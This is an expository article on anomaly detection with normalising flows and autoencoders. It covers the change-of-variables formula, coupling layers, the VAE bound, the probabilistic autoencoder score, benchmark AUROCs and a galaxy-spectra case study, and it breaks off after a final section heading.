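# Anomaly detection with autoencoders and normalising flows, and where likelihood fails

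## What does a density-based anomaly detector compute?

Anomaly detection means deciding whether an input is unlike the normal data that a model has learned from. Banks use it to detect fraudulent card payments, manufacturers to find damaged parts, and doctors to spot signs of disease. Most of these settings have plenty of normal examples but few labelled anomalies, which rarely cover everything that can go wrong. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual approach, which is to learn a model of normality from normal data alone and treat deviations from that model as anomalies.

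Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is closely related to anomaly detection. In-distribution data come from the source that produced the training data, and OOD data come from a different source. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. Some authors also distinguish between anomalies, outliers and novelties. If cats are the normal class, a dog is an anomaly, a rare breed such as the LaPerm is an outlier, and a newly created breed is a novelty. Ruff and colleagues use one word for all three because the methods for finding them are essentially the same. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, likewise treat OOD detection and anomaly detection as a single task.

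The kind of anomaly matters more in practice. A cut in a carpet is a low-level anomaly that changes the texture of the image. A dog among cats is a semantic anomaly, and it may barely show in the raw pixels, because a white cat can be closer, pixel by pixel, to a white dog than to a black cat.

Density-based anomaly detection goes back at least to Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994). In industry, it was hard to demonstrate that a trained neural network would remain reliable in routine use, and inputs that differed from the training data were an important potential source of error. Bishop therefore proposed a quantitative measure of novelty and demonstrated it on the monitoring of oil flow in pipelines. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2021) states Bishop's rule in modern notation. The detector fits a density p(x) to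 the normal data, accepts an input if p(x) is above a chosen threshold λ, and rejects it otherwise. A common choice of λ keeps 95% of the normal probability in the accepted region.

Two arguments support treating low-density inputs as anomalies. Infinitely many regions contain 95% of a distribution. For a bell curve, one could cut off both tails, one tail, or a thin slice from the middle. Thresholding the density selects the region with the smallest volume, which is sensible if normal data are concentrated and anomalies are not. The Neyman–Pearson lemma gives a more exact justification. It states that the best test between two known distributions ranks inputs by the ratio of the two densities (see the review for physicists by Duarte, Seljak and Terao, 2025, in *Machine Learning*). If anomalies are equally likely everywhere, their density is constant, and ranking by the ratio is the same as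 ranking by low p(x). Ruff and colleagues point out that several classic detectors make this uniform assumption without stating it. If real anomalies cluster in particular places, the lemma no longer supports ranking by low density.

### Density and probability

Density is probability per unit of volume at a point. Integrating it over a region gives a probability. Where the density is constant, this means multiplying it by the region's volume. Suppose a machine cuts rods whose lengths are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1 metres. The probability density is 10 per metre, although a probability can't exceed 1. In millimetres, it is 0.01 per millimetre. The probability that a rod is between 20 and 30 millimetres long is 0.1 in either unit.

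For this reason, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, caution that the density at a single data point cannot be interpreted as a probability. The logarithm of the density that a trained model assigns to an input is still conventionally called the input's log-likelihood, even when the input comes from a different distribution than the training data.

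On images the numbers become very large. Dinh, Krueger and Bengio (2014), in *NICE*, an early flow model, reported an average log-likelihood of 1,980.50 on images of handwritten digits and 5,371.78 on small colour photographs. A probability cannot exceed 1, so its logarithm cannot be positive, and these are plainly densities. They also depend on the units. Dinh and colleagues scaled the pixels of the photographs to run from −1 to 1, while for most of their other datasets they used 0 to 1. Each photograph has 3,072 pixel values, and doubling the width of every one of them lowers the log-density by 3,072 × log 2, or about 2,129, without any change to the pictures. (All logarithms here are natural ones.)

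### Changing variables

A normalising flow is an invertible network f that maps data x to a point z, so that the mapped data follow a simple base distribution p_z, usually a standard normal. *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference* (Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2019) explains that "flow" refers to the path samples follow through a series of transformations, and "normalising" to the effect of those transformations on samples in the direction from data to base. The density of x follows from the fact that a map can move probability around and stretch the space it occupies, but cannot create or destroy probability.

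In one dimension, take a very short interval of width dx around x. The map sends it to an interval around f(x) of width |df/dx| · dx. Both intervals must hold the same probability, so

p(x) · dx = p_z(f(x)) · |df/dx| · dx.

Cancelling dx and taking logarithms gives

log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |df/dx|.

If the map squeezes an interval to half its width, the density on the data side is half the density on the base side, because the same probability fills twice the space there. With many dimensions, the derivative becomes the Jacobian matrix, a table of the rate at which each output changes with each input. The absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which the map stretches or shrinks a small volume near x. The formula is then

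log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det df/dx|.

The part with p_z is the base term, and the part with the determinant is the volume term.

Suppose a flow maps a single input x to z = (x − 10)/2 and has a standard normal base, so that x is normal with mean 10 and standard deviation 2. The derivative is 1/2 everywhere, so the volume term is log(1/2), or −0.69. At x = 10, z is 0, where the standard normal has log-density −0.92, and the total is about −1.61. At x = 16, z is 3. The base term falls by 3²/2 = 4.5 to −5.42, and the total is about −6.11. The density at 16 is about 90 times lower than at 10. A threshold that accepts 95% of normal inputs lies at a log-density of about −3.53. With this threshold, the detector accepts everything between 6.08 and 13.92 and flags 16 as an anomaly.

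Training adjusts the network to maximise the average log-likelihood of the training data. The volume term stops the network from doing this by simply shrinking all the data towards z = 0, where the base density peaks. For example, z = (x − 10)/200 would give nearly every input a base term of about −0.92, the highest possible. But the volume term would drop to log(1/200), or −5.30, for a total near −6.22, whereas the correct flow averages −2.11 on the same data.

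Layers combine easily because running one invertible map after another multiplies their determinants, so the volume terms add up. Papamakarios and colleagues also show that, under mild conditions, some flow can produce any given well-behaved target distribution from a simple base. The determinant is hard to compute in practice. The number of steps in standard methods grows with the cube of the number of inputs, so an image with 3,072 pixel values takes roughly 29 billion steps per layer.

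### Coupling layers

The common way out is to build the network from layers whose Jacobian is triangular, because the determinant of a triangular matrix is just the product of its diagonal entries. Dinh, Sohl-Dickstein and Bengio (2016), in *Density estimation using Real NVP*, introduced the version that most later work adopted, the affine coupling layer. It splits the input into two parts, x_a and x_b, copies x_a unchanged, and scales and shifts x_b by amounts that depend on x_a:

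y_a = x_a

y_b = x_b · exp(s(x_a)) + t(x_a)

Here s and t are neural networks with one output for each value in x_b, and the multiplication is element by element.

To undo the layer, note that x_a is still there, as y_a. One can feed it to s and t again, subtract the shift and divide out the scale:

x_b = (y_b − t(y_a)) · exp(−s(y_a))

Computing the inverse never requires inverting s or t, so both can be arbitrarily deep and complicated. The division never fails because exp(s) is always positive.

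The Jacobian has four blocks. The copied part depends only on itself, which gives an identity block and, next to it, a block of zeros. The changed part, y_b, depends on x_a in a complicated way, but that block is below the diagonal and doesn't affect the determinant. The dependence of y_b on x_b gives a diagonal block with entries exp(s₁), exp(s₂) and so on. The determinant is their product, exp(s₁ + s₂ + …), so its logarithm is the sum of the outputs of s.

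If the inputs are x_a = 1 and x_b = 3, and the networks return s(1) = 0.5 and t(1) = −2, then y_b = 3 × e^0.5 − 2 ≈ 2.946. Inverting the layer recovers x_b = (2.946 + 2)/e^0.5 ≈ 3. The layer adds 0.5 to the log-likelihood through the volume term.

A single coupling layer leaves half of its input unchanged, so a flow stacks many layers and changes the split each time. The best-known designs differ in how they change the split and in whether each layer scales the other half as well as shifting it.

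NICE, the oldest of the three flows that recur in this literature, uses layers that only shift values, with y_b = x_b + t(x_a). Such a layer preserves volume, so its log-determinant is zero. Dinh and colleagues used four of these layers, alternating between odd and even positions, because at least three are needed for every input value to influence every other. The model then multiplies each dimension by a learned scaling factor. The volume term is therefore the sum of the logarithms of those factors, which is the same for every input.

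RealNVP adds scaling by exp(s), so its volume term varies with the input. For images, Dinh and colleagues alternated between splitting the values in a checkerboard pattern over the pixels and splitting them by channel (the values stored at each position, such as red, green and blue). At intervals, the network also stops transforming half of the values, which saves memory and computation.

*Glow* (Kingma and Dhariwal, 2018) keeps the affine coupling of earlier flows but replaces their reversal of the channel order with a 1×1 convolution, which multiplies the channels at each position by a learned matrix W. On an image of height h and width w, this adds h · w · log |det W| to the log-likelihood, and W is small enough that computing the term takes little compute. Each step also includes actnorm, a learned scale and shift per channel. The log-likelihood terms from the convolution and actnorm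 don't depend on the image's pixel values, so only the coupling layers make Glow's volume term vary between images of the same size.

Nalisnick and colleagues classify flows by their Jacobian determinant. A flow is volume-preserving if the determinant is always one, constant-volume if it is some other fixed number, and non-volume-preserving if it changes with the input. NICE with its final scaling is constant-volume, while RealNVP and Glow are non-volume-preserving. Adding the same constant to every score does not change the order of the scores, so a constant-volume flow ranks inputs by the base term alone. In RealNVP or Glow, an input can also score well because of how the network changes the volume around it.

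### Autoencoders and the variational bound

An autoencoder instead uses an encoder e to compress the input x to a short code e(x), and a decoder g to reconstruct the input approximately from that code. Training minimises the reconstruction error, usually the squared distance ‖x − g(e(x))‖². If the encoder and decoder are both linear, the result amounts to principal component analysis, which keeps only the few directions in which the data vary most.

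An autoencoder trained to compress only normal data should reconstruct normal inputs well and others badly, so a large reconstruction error suggests an anomaly. This works only if the bottleneck code is short enough. Duarte and colleagues warn that with a wide code and a flexible network, the whole map approaches the identity, so it reconstructs any input well. The code length therefore needs tuning, which is difficult without labelled anomalies.

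The reconstruction error measures how far an input lies from the set of outputs the decoder can produce. It is also not a density, because it doesn't measure how common an input is within that set. Fitting a normalising flow to the autoencoder's codes is one way to estimate this.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) builds the probability into the autoencoder itself. It starts from a story about how the data arise: draw a code z from a standard normal distribution p(z), decode it, and add Gaussian noise. This defines p(x|z), the density of x given the code. The density of x alone is an average over all possible codes,

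p(x) = ∫ p(x|z) · p(z) dz,

and with a neural network as the decoder nobody can compute this integral exactly. Most codes have practically nothing to do with a given x, so sampling them at random does not help much either.

The VAE's encoder therefore proposes plausible codes. For each x it outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution q(z), from which to draw them. Rewriting the integral as an average over q gives

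log p(x) = log E_q[ p(x|z) · p(z) / q(z) ],

where E_q means the average over codes drawn from q. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), and so

log p(x) ≥ E_q[ log p(x|z) ] − KL(q ‖ p).

The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, which training maximises. With Gaussian noise, log p(x|z) is a constant minus a multiple of the squared reconstruction error, so the objective still includes the usual autoencoder loss. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q ‖ p) measures how far q departs from the standard normal and is zero when they coincide. It penalises an encoder that needs very specific codes.

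A simple example shows how far the bound can fall below the true log-likelihood. Let z be a single standard normal number and let x be z plus independent standard normal noise, so that x is normal with mean 0 and variance 2. At x = 2 the true log-likelihood is −2.27. The ideal encoder would output a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1/2, and the bound would equal the true value. If the encoder gets the mean right but gives a variance of 1, the averaged log p(x|z) is −1.92, the divergence is 0.5, and the bound is −2.42. The gap of 0.15 comes from the encoder's error in the variance. This matters for a detector because the gap can vary between inputs, so the bound can rank two inputs in the opposite order from the true likelihood.

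Autoregressive and diffusion models also provide likelihoods, as flows and VAEs do. Autoregressive models such as PixelCNN predict each pixel from the ones before it and multiply the resulting conditional probabilities. Diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise, yield a log-likelihood through an equivalent continuous-time flow.

### Likelihoods on images

Most of the evidence on density-based detectors comes from a few public image datasets. Researchers typically train on one dataset and use another as the out-of-distribution data, which requires the images in both to have the same pixel dimensions.

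| Dataset | Contents | Usual number of input values |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits in grey | 784 (28 × 28) |
| FashionMNIST | Items of clothing in grey | 784 (28 × 28) |
| CIFAR-10 | Colour photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes | 3,072 (32 × 32 × 3) |
| SVHN | House numbers cut from colour street photographs | 3,072 (32 × 32 × 3) |
| CelebA | Celebrity faces in colour, cropped and resized | 12,288 (64 × 64 × 3), or 3,072 when paired with SVHN |

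Pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, but a flow models continuous quantities. A flow trained directly on these values could raise its likelihood without limit by placing ever narrower and taller spikes of density on the whole numbers. Researchers therefore add random noise as wide as the gap between neighbouring pixel levels before training. The log-density averaged over this noise is a lower bound on the log-probability of the original, discrete image.

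Papers usually report results in bits per dimension, which is the negative log-likelihood converted to bits and divided by the number of input values D, or −log p(x)/(D · log 2), with pixels on their original scale of 256 levels. A lower value means a higher likelihood. The unit comes from data compression, where it corresponds to the number of bits needed to store each pixel value. A model that treats all 256 levels as equally likely scores exactly 8. On CIFAR-10, Kingma and Dhariwal report 3.35 bits per dimension for Glow against 3.49 for RealNVP.

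The older NICE result on CIFAR-10 can be converted to the same scale. Its log-likelihood of 5,371.78 equals −2.52 bits per dimension when pixels range from −1 to 1. Each pixel level is then 1/128 wide, which adds 7 bits, giving about 4.48 bits per dimension.

A small difference in bits per dimension can mean a very large difference in density. For an image with 3,072 values, a gap of one bit per dimension means that one density is 2 to the power of 3,072 times the other.

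### From a score to an alarm

A trained model gives each input a log-likelihood, but the user must choose the threshold. The direct method is to score a set of normal inputs and set the threshold so that the tolerated fraction of them falls below it. With 1,000 normal inputs and a tolerated false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold goes just above the fiftieth lowest score. It is safer to use normal inputs that the model was not trained on, because a very flexible density model can concentrate its density on individual training examples, as Duarte and colleagues note. A threshold taken from the inflated scores of those examples would reject too many new normal inputs.

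How many false alarms to tolerate depends on the use. Ruff and colleagues suggest a stricter detector where missing an anomaly is harmful, as in medical diagnosis, and a more lenient one for monitoring tasks that produce a lot of data. The choice is harder when anomalies are rare. Suppose one input in 1,000 is anomalous, and the detector catches 90% of anomalies with a 5% false-alarm rate. It raises about 51 alarms per 1,000 inputs, and on average fewer than one of them is real.

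Researchers use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. The curve plots the share of anomalies caught against the share of normal inputs wrongly rejected as the threshold varies. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen anomaly gets a more anomalous score than a randomly chosen normal input, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. For example, suppose three normal inputs have negative log-likelihoods of 1, 2 and 4, and two anomalies have 3 and 5. The anomaly scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of an anomaly and a normal input, so the AUROC is 0.83.

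The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it is the same for the density, its logarithm or bits per dimension. Computing it requires labelled anomalies, and the result holds only for those anomalies. It can fall below 0.5, which means that the detector ranks the two groups the wrong way round. Kim and colleagues cite an extreme case of this likelihood inversion, in which a Glow model with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and SVHN as the anomalies had an AUROC of 0.064. In about 94% of pairs with one image from each dataset, the SVHN house number got the higher likelihood.

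## How does an autoencoder followed by a normalising flow score an input?

An autoencoder followed by a normalising flow measures how badly the decoder reproduces an input and how common the input's code is among the codes of normal data. Böhm and Seljak (2020), in *Probabilistic Auto-Encoder*, train an ordinary autoencoder, fit a flow to its codes, and derive an anomaly score with one part for each measurement. (Tan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MSS-PAE*, use the same name for a different model, in which the autoencoder also estimates its own uncertainty.) The two networks are combined because each has a weakness on its own.

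### Anomalies that an autoencoder reconstructs well

Bouman and Heskes (2025) proved in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* that reconstruction error can miss anomalies arbitrarily far from the normal data. Their simplest case is principal component analysis (PCA), which projects each input onto the flat surface spanned by the few directions it keeps. This surface extends infinitely, and PCA reconstructs every point on it with zero error. If all the normal data lie on the diagonal between (0, 0) and (1, 1), PCA also reconstructs (1,000, 1,000) perfectly, because that point is on the same diagonal. An autoencoder with only linear layers fails in the same way.

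Non-linear networks can do this too. Most use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Far enough outside the training data, moving further out no longer switches any unit on or off, so the network behaves like a linear one. Bouman and Heskes trained a small ReLU autoencoder on 100 points from a two-dimensional bell curve. Well outside the data, they found a region that it reconstructed almost perfectly, with lower error than in much of the area the normal points occupied. Sigmoid units, whose output levels off at both ends, mostly avoided this, but when the normal data formed two clusters, they produced a band of low error between them.

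The same thing happened with images. Bouman and Heskes trained a convolutional autoencoder with a two-number code on the digits 4, 5 and 7, then decoded a point outside the cloud of training codes. The decoded image resembled none of the three digits, yet its reconstruction error was 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47. A second network, trained on 0 and 1, reconstructed a blend of the two digits with an error of 0.022, while the lowest error on its training images was 1.61.

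Both shapes came from a deliberate search for weak spots, so they can't be used to estimate how often such anomalies will occur in practice. The low-error regions also depended on the random seed and the choice of digits, and some disappeared after one pass through the training data and returned after the next, which makes them hard to notice without labelled anomalies. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for these regions before relying on a detector, using gradient descent when the code has too many dimensions for a grid search.

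Some natural data cause the same problem. In *Uncertainty-Aware Ankle Exoskeleton Control* (2025), the controller of a powered ankle device had to recognise movements outside its training data. Reconstruction error worked poorly, probably because much of the unfamiliar data came from people standing still, and a nearly flat signal is easy to reconstruct. The alternative was to measure how isolated each code was among its neighbours. *Risk-Based Thresholding for Reliable Anomaly Detection in Concentrated Solar Power Plants* (2025) gives examples of anomalous thermal images that are reconstructed well but have low density.

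Reconstruction error is still a respectable score. *Revisiting Energy-based Tabular Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports that the autoencoder was among the strongest detectors that need no labels in the ADBench benchmark. However, the failures of reconstruction error are hard to predict, and a second measurement that does not depend on the decoder could catch some of them. It would probably catch the shape built from the 4-5-7 network, because that shape's code lies away from the training codes. The blend of 0 and 1 is harder to catch because its code sits where the two classes meet. Bouman and Heskes caution that distances and densities among codes do not always work.

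### Directions that hardly vary

A flow fitted directly to the pixels needs no reconstruction, but it has to model every direction in the data, including those in which the data barely vary. In FashionMNIST's pictures of clothing on a black background, for example, the corner pixels are nearly always black. Böhm and Seljak found that 83 PCA directions capture 90% of the variance in these 784-pixel images, and that MNIST needs 86.

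In a linear Gaussian model, a direction with variance λ contributes

−0.5 [1 + ln(2πλ)]

to the average log-likelihood. For λ = 1 this is about −1.4, and for λ = 10⁻⁶ it is about +5.5. The second value is realistic: on a scale from 0 to 1, a permanently black pixel has a variance of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ once researchers have added the usual noise. A hundred directions like this add roughly 549 to the average log-likelihood, and the sum grows without limit as λ approaches zero. Training for maximum likelihood can therefore depend mostly on the exact width of near-constant directions, whether or not these help to tell clothing from digits.

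A direction with very small variance λ adds −0.5 [ln(2πλ) + d²/λ] to the log-likelihood of an input at distance d from the mean along that direction. The ln(2πλ) term makes a large contribution, but it does no harm because it is the same for every input. The d²/λ term causes trouble because it magnifies small differences between inputs. With λ = 10⁻⁶, a deviation of 0.005, little more than one grey level, lowers the log-likelihood by 12.5, as much as a deviation of five standard deviations in a direction where the data really vary.

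Errors in λ also affect the score, and small variances are hard to estimate from limited data. Suppose the model sets λ to 10⁻⁶ when the true variance is 4 × 10⁻⁶. Normal images then lose an average of 2 nats of log-likelihood in this direction, while an outlier that hardly varies there loses almost nothing. Over a hundred such directions, the outlier gains an advantage of about 200 nats, which can hide a lot of unusual content elsewhere in the image.

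Böhm and Seljak's remedy is to discard these directions before estimating a density. In the 2022 revision of their paper, they first tried this with probabilistic PCA, which fits a Gaussian to the PCA codes and treats the discarded directions as noise. They fitted the model to FashionMNIST and used MNIST as the outliers. The density of the codes reached its best AUROC, 0.980, with 127 components. The density of the whole image under the same kind of model reached 0.974 with 37 components.

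The gap between those two figures is small, so the experiment is better evidence for discarding directions than for scoring the codes alone. Finding the best number of components also required the MNIST outliers. The variance formula is exact only for Gaussian models. For a flow, which can bend and stretch the data, it is only a reasonable analogy.

### Deriving the score

The probabilistic autoencoder applies the same idea to non-linear networks. Training has two stages. In the first, the encoder e and the decoder g learn to minimise the average squared reconstruction error, as in any autoencoder. Both networks then stay fixed, and the encoder turns each training input x into a code z = e(x) with K numbers, far fewer than the N in x.

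In the second stage, a flow b learns to map these codes to a standard normal distribution. The latent density of a code follows from the change-of-variables formula:

log p(z) = log p_u(b(z)) + log |det J|,

where p_u is the standard normal density and J is the Jacobian matrix of b at z. The flow is much cheaper to train than one on pixels because it works with, say, 64 numbers rather than 784. For codes of up to 32 numbers, Böhm and Seljak used a RealNVP flow. For longer codes they switched to neural spline flows, which replace the scale and shift of a coupling layer with more flexible curves.

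The encoder is frozen because, if it were trained only to raise the latent density, it could squeeze all the codes together and increase the density without limit. Duarte and colleagues explain that a flow is needed because nothing makes the codes from an ordinary autoencoder follow a normal distribution, so a Gaussian would describe them poorly.

These two stages give a density for codes. To get one for inputs, Böhm and Seljak assume that an input is a decoded code plus independent Gaussian noise, whose level σᵢ for each pixel i is that pixel's typical reconstruction error on validation data. The density of x is then ∫ p(x|z) · p(z) dz, the same integral over codes that a VAE bounds from below, except that p(z) now comes from the trained flow. Böhm and Seljak estimate it with Laplace's approximation instead of using a lower bound. The product inside the integral is large for codes that reconstruct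 x well and are common among normal data. Let z′ be the code where it is largest. The approximation replaces the product with a bell curve that has the same height and curvature at z′, because the area under a bell curve has a simple formula. If the code is a single number, the area is the height times √(2π/h), where h is the curvature of the product's negative logarithm at z′.

With K numbers in the code, the curvature becomes a K × K matrix, the Hessian H, and the result is

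log p(x) ≈ log p(x|z′) + log p(z′) − ½ log det H + (K/2) log 2π.

Böhm and Seljak computed H from first derivatives only, leaving out the more expensive second derivatives. Even so, it suffered from numerical noise that made the density estimates less accurate, and they dropped the term. Without the constants, the final score is

s(x) = −½ Σᵢ (xᵢ − gᵢ(z′))²/σᵢ² − ½ ‖b(z′)‖² + log |det J|.

The sum over pixels is a weighted reconstruction error, and the rest is the latent density. A low score indicates an anomaly. Finding z′ exactly takes a separate search for each input, but Böhm and Seljak report that the encoder's output e(x) works very well in its place.

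The dropped term, ½ log det H, varies between inputs, so the score is no longer a normalised density. When the noise is small, this term is, up to a constant, the logarithm of the factor by which the decoder stretches volume around z′. For example, a network with a one-number code might perfectly reconstruct two inputs, A and B, whose codes have equal latent density. If the output moves by one unit per unit change in the code near A, and by ten near B, the same probability is spread over ten times the distance near B, and the density there is ten times lower. The Hessian term would have lowered B's score by log 10, about 2.3, relative to A's, but without it the two scores are equal. The ranking therefore depends partly on how the encoder spaces its codes. If the flow and the decoder are both linear, H is the same everywhere and dropping the term does not affect the ranking.

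### A two-dimensional example

Suppose each input has two coordinates and the code is simply the first one. The decoder returns that coordinate and sets the second to zero. The latent density is standard normal, and the reconstruction scale for the second coordinate is 0.1. The first coordinate always comes back exactly, so it adds nothing to the error. Omitting constants, the score is

s(x₁, x₂) = −½ x₂²/0.1² − ½ x₁².

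| Input | Reconstruction part | Latent part | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | −50 | 0 | −50 |
| (5, 0) | 0 | −12.5 | −12.5 |
| (0.5, 0.05) | −0.125 | −0.125 | −0.25 |

The point (0, 1) has the most common code, so a detector that used only latent density would rank it as normal. The point (5, 0) has a reconstruction error of zero, like the distant point on the diagonal in the PCA example, and only its rare code marks it as anomalous. The third point has an ordinary code and an ordinary reconstruction error.

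If the normal data follow this model, a threshold of about −3.0 accepts 95% of them. The sum can also flag inputs that are only moderately unusual in each coordinate. For example, both coordinates of (1.8, 0.18) are 1.8 standard deviations from their means. Each would pass a 95% test on its own, but the combined score is −3.24, which is below the threshold.

On images, the two parts of the score differ greatly in size. If the errors of 784 pixels were independent and Gaussian, the reconstruction part would average −392 for normal images, with a standard deviation of about 20. For a code of 64 numbers that the flow maps to a standard normal, the term −½ ‖b(z′)‖² would average −32, with a standard deviation of under 6. Random variation in the reconstruction part could easily hide a real difference in the codes. This may be one reason to use the two parts separately, as Böhm and Seljak did in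 their experiments.

### Clothing against digits

Böhm and Seljak trained their models on FashionMNIST and used its test set of clothing images as the normal data. The outliers were MNIST digits, handwritten characters from Omniglot, and flipped versions of the clothing images. For comparison, they quoted results for an importance-weighted autoencoder from *WAIC, but Why?* (Choi, Jang and Alemi, 2018). This autoencoder is a VAE that averages over several weighted codes, 16 in this case, to get a tighter bound on the log-likelihood.

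The table gives AUROCs from both papers, along with figures from the 2022 revision, in which Böhm and Seljak trained their own VAEs for comparison.

| Score | MNIST | Omniglot | Clothing, mirrored | Clothing, upside down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent density, K = 64 (2020) | 0.997 | 0.981 | 0.698 | 0.891 |
| Reconstruction error, K = 4 (2020) | 0.986 | 0.916 | 0.689 | 0.880 |
| Latent density, K = 40 (2022) | 0.997 | 0.974 | 0.688 | 0.879 |
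| ELBO of a VAE with a flow, K = 40 (2022) | 0.963 | 0.922 | 0.676 | 0.899 |
| Importance-weighted bound (Choi and colleagues) | 0.423 | 0.568 | 0.594 | 0.668 |
| VAE divergence term (Choi and colleagues) | 0.871 | 0.832 | 0.534 | 0.586 |

Against MNIST, the importance-weighted autoencoder did worse than guessing, while latent density was almost perfect. Every method had trouble with mirrored clothing. Choi and colleagues point out that many trousers and dresses are symmetrical, so mirroring changes them little.

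The jump from 0.423 to 0.997 exaggerates what latent density contributes, because the two figures come from different networks with different training. Choi and colleagues trained their VAE for 5,000 steps, whereas Böhm and Seljak made at least 500 passes through the training set. When Böhm and Seljak trained VAEs with the same encoder and decoder design as their model, the ELBO reached between 0.909 and 0.963 against MNIST, depending on the variant, and they saw no catastrophic failure on this pair. Compared with these VAEs, latent density improves the result by 0.03 to 0.09, which is still useful.

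Choi and colleagues also tried a score based on the codes, which the 2020 comparison left out. This score is the divergence term of the VAE's bound, measured here against a learned distribution of codes. It scored 0.871 against MNIST, while the likelihood bound of the same VAE scored 0.423. Choi and colleagues traced the bound's failure to its reconstruction term, which made up most of the total. The decoded digits were barely recognisable, but their pixel errors were close to those of the clothing.

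Böhm and Seljak (2022) made a similar comparison by splitting the ELBO of a VAE with a flow into its parts. The part closest to latent density scored 0.996 against MNIST, almost the same as the probabilistic autoencoder. So the advantage seems to come from scoring codes, and training in two stages is a convenient but unnecessary way to achieve it. In particle physics, Ostdiek (2021) found that a VAE for spotting unexpected collision events worked best without a decoding step.

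### Why the code length decides which score works

The two best results in the 2020 paper come from codes of very different lengths. Böhm and Seljak compared the scores at several values of K and found that reconstruction error detected anomalies better than latent density until K reached about 16. Latent density was better at larger values, where reconstruction error soon became irrelevant.

Their pictures of reconstructed digits explain half of this. With a code of four numbers, the decoder can produce little besides clothing, so its reconstruction of a digit looks like a garment and the reconstruction error is large. As the code grows to 8, 16 and 32 numbers, the reconstructions look more like the original digits and the error shrinks.

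Latent density probably becomes a better anomaly score with a longer code for a related reason. A four-number code can hold little of the information that distinguishes a digit from a garment, so a digit can get nearly the same code as a shirt or a shoe. With a longer code, this information appears in the code instead of the reconstruction error, so the flow can detect it.

The crossover at sixteen numbers is not a general rule. In Bouman and Heskes's experiments, networks with two-number codes still reconstructed some anomalies almost perfectly. The crossover will also depend on how varied the normal data are and how powerful the networks are.

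### How much tuning the method needs

Böhm and Seljak wrote in 2020 that their detector gives consistently high AUROCs "without any parameter tuning". This is fair in the sense that training uses no outliers and the score has no weight to set between its two parts. They contrasted their detector with likelihood-ratio methods, which at the time needed some outliers for calibration.

But the quoted results use K = 64 for latent density and K = 4 for reconstruction error, so each score appears at a code length that suits it. Someone with a new dataset would have to choose a code length and a score without knowing at which K the better score changes, which Böhm and Seljak used outliers to find. Their results table also has no AUROC for the combined score they derived. They mention that the best weighting of its two parts could be found for each K, but they decided against this because the weight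 would be another parameter to tune.

The 2022 results ease part of this worry. Latent density with K = 40 again scored 0.997 against MNIST, so on this pair the exact length matters little once it is well above the crossover. The revised paper also describes about 30 shorter training runs, which were used to choose settings such as the learning rate and batch size by comparing reconstruction error on held-out normal images. This criterion is practical because it needs no anomalies, although a low reconstruction error does not guarantee good detection.

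In *Fast and efficient identification of anomalous galaxy spectra with neural density estimation*, Böhm, Kim and Juneau (2023) ran about 1,500 short trials to choose the autoencoder's design and settings. They considered codes of 2 to 14 numbers and settled on 10. *AI based Out-Of-Distribution Analysis of Sea Surface Height Data* (2023) kept the architecture of an earlier ocean model but doubled the code from 64 numbers to 128.

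The range of test data is a more serious limit than tuning. All the OOD tests in the 2020 paper used models trained on FashionMNIST. For the revision, Böhm and Seljak added tests in which a model learns one class of MNIST or CIFAR-10 and treats the other nine as anomalies. The mean AUROC was 0.975 on MNIST but only 0.604 on CIFAR-10, where two of the ten classes scored below 0.5. An earlier method that trains the autoencoder and the density model jointly did about equally well, with means of 0.975 and 0.608.

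Telling one kind of photographed object from nine others is a semantic task, and much harder than telling clothing from digits. Neither version of the paper includes a test of CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the pair on which Glow did badly. The excellent results on FashionMNIST are therefore weak evidence of how well the method works on colour photographs.

### What each score finds in galaxy spectra

The galaxy study is a better test of whether the two scores complement each other, because its anomalies were not chosen in advance. Böhm and colleagues used 349,104 galaxy spectra from the Sloan Digital Sky Survey, each recording a galaxy's brightness across 1,000 wavelength bins. Galaxy spectra suit the method because astronomers already knew that a few numbers describe most of the variation among them.

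Telescope data are noisy and have gaps, and in an earlier attempt the spectra ranked most anomalous tended to be those with many missing values. Böhm and colleagues therefore trained a first autoencoder that weights each error by the known measurement noise and skips the gaps. They fed its cleaned and completed spectra into a second autoencoder, and the flow learned the density of the second autoencoder's codes. The flow also took each object's class into account, so that rare classes such as quasars would dominate the list of outliers less.

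For their detailed analysis, Böhm and colleagues sorted galaxies that form few new stars into five groups by redshift, a measure of distance. From each group they took the eight spectra with the lowest latent density and the eight with the largest reconstruction error, then inspected them all by eye. Only six objects appeared on both lists of 40.

Most of the outliers found by latent density were E+A galaxies, whose spectra combine the light of old and young stars. They are rare, but the training data contained some, so the autoencoder could usually reconstruct them well. Reconstruction error picked out a different group. In 18 of the 40 cases, two objects overlapped in the telescope's view, and the decoder could not reproduce the mixture. Others contained light from the Earth's atmosphere or errors in data processing. Böhm and colleagues concluded that latent density is good at finding rare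 objects with counterparts in the training data, and reconstruction error at finding objects with none. In the two-dimensional example, the point (5, 0) corresponds to the first kind of object and (0, 1) to the second.

Böhm and colleagues had no labels for a full set of anomalies, so they could not measure how many each score missed. The rankings were robust to changes in the network design or the random seed, although they note that in principle the ranking depends on the code length and on how the data are prepared. Known supernovae had lower latent densities than most galaxies but were not separated from the other unusual spectra, so a search for supernovae would need a score calibrated for that purpose.

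## How else can an autoencoder be given a probability density?

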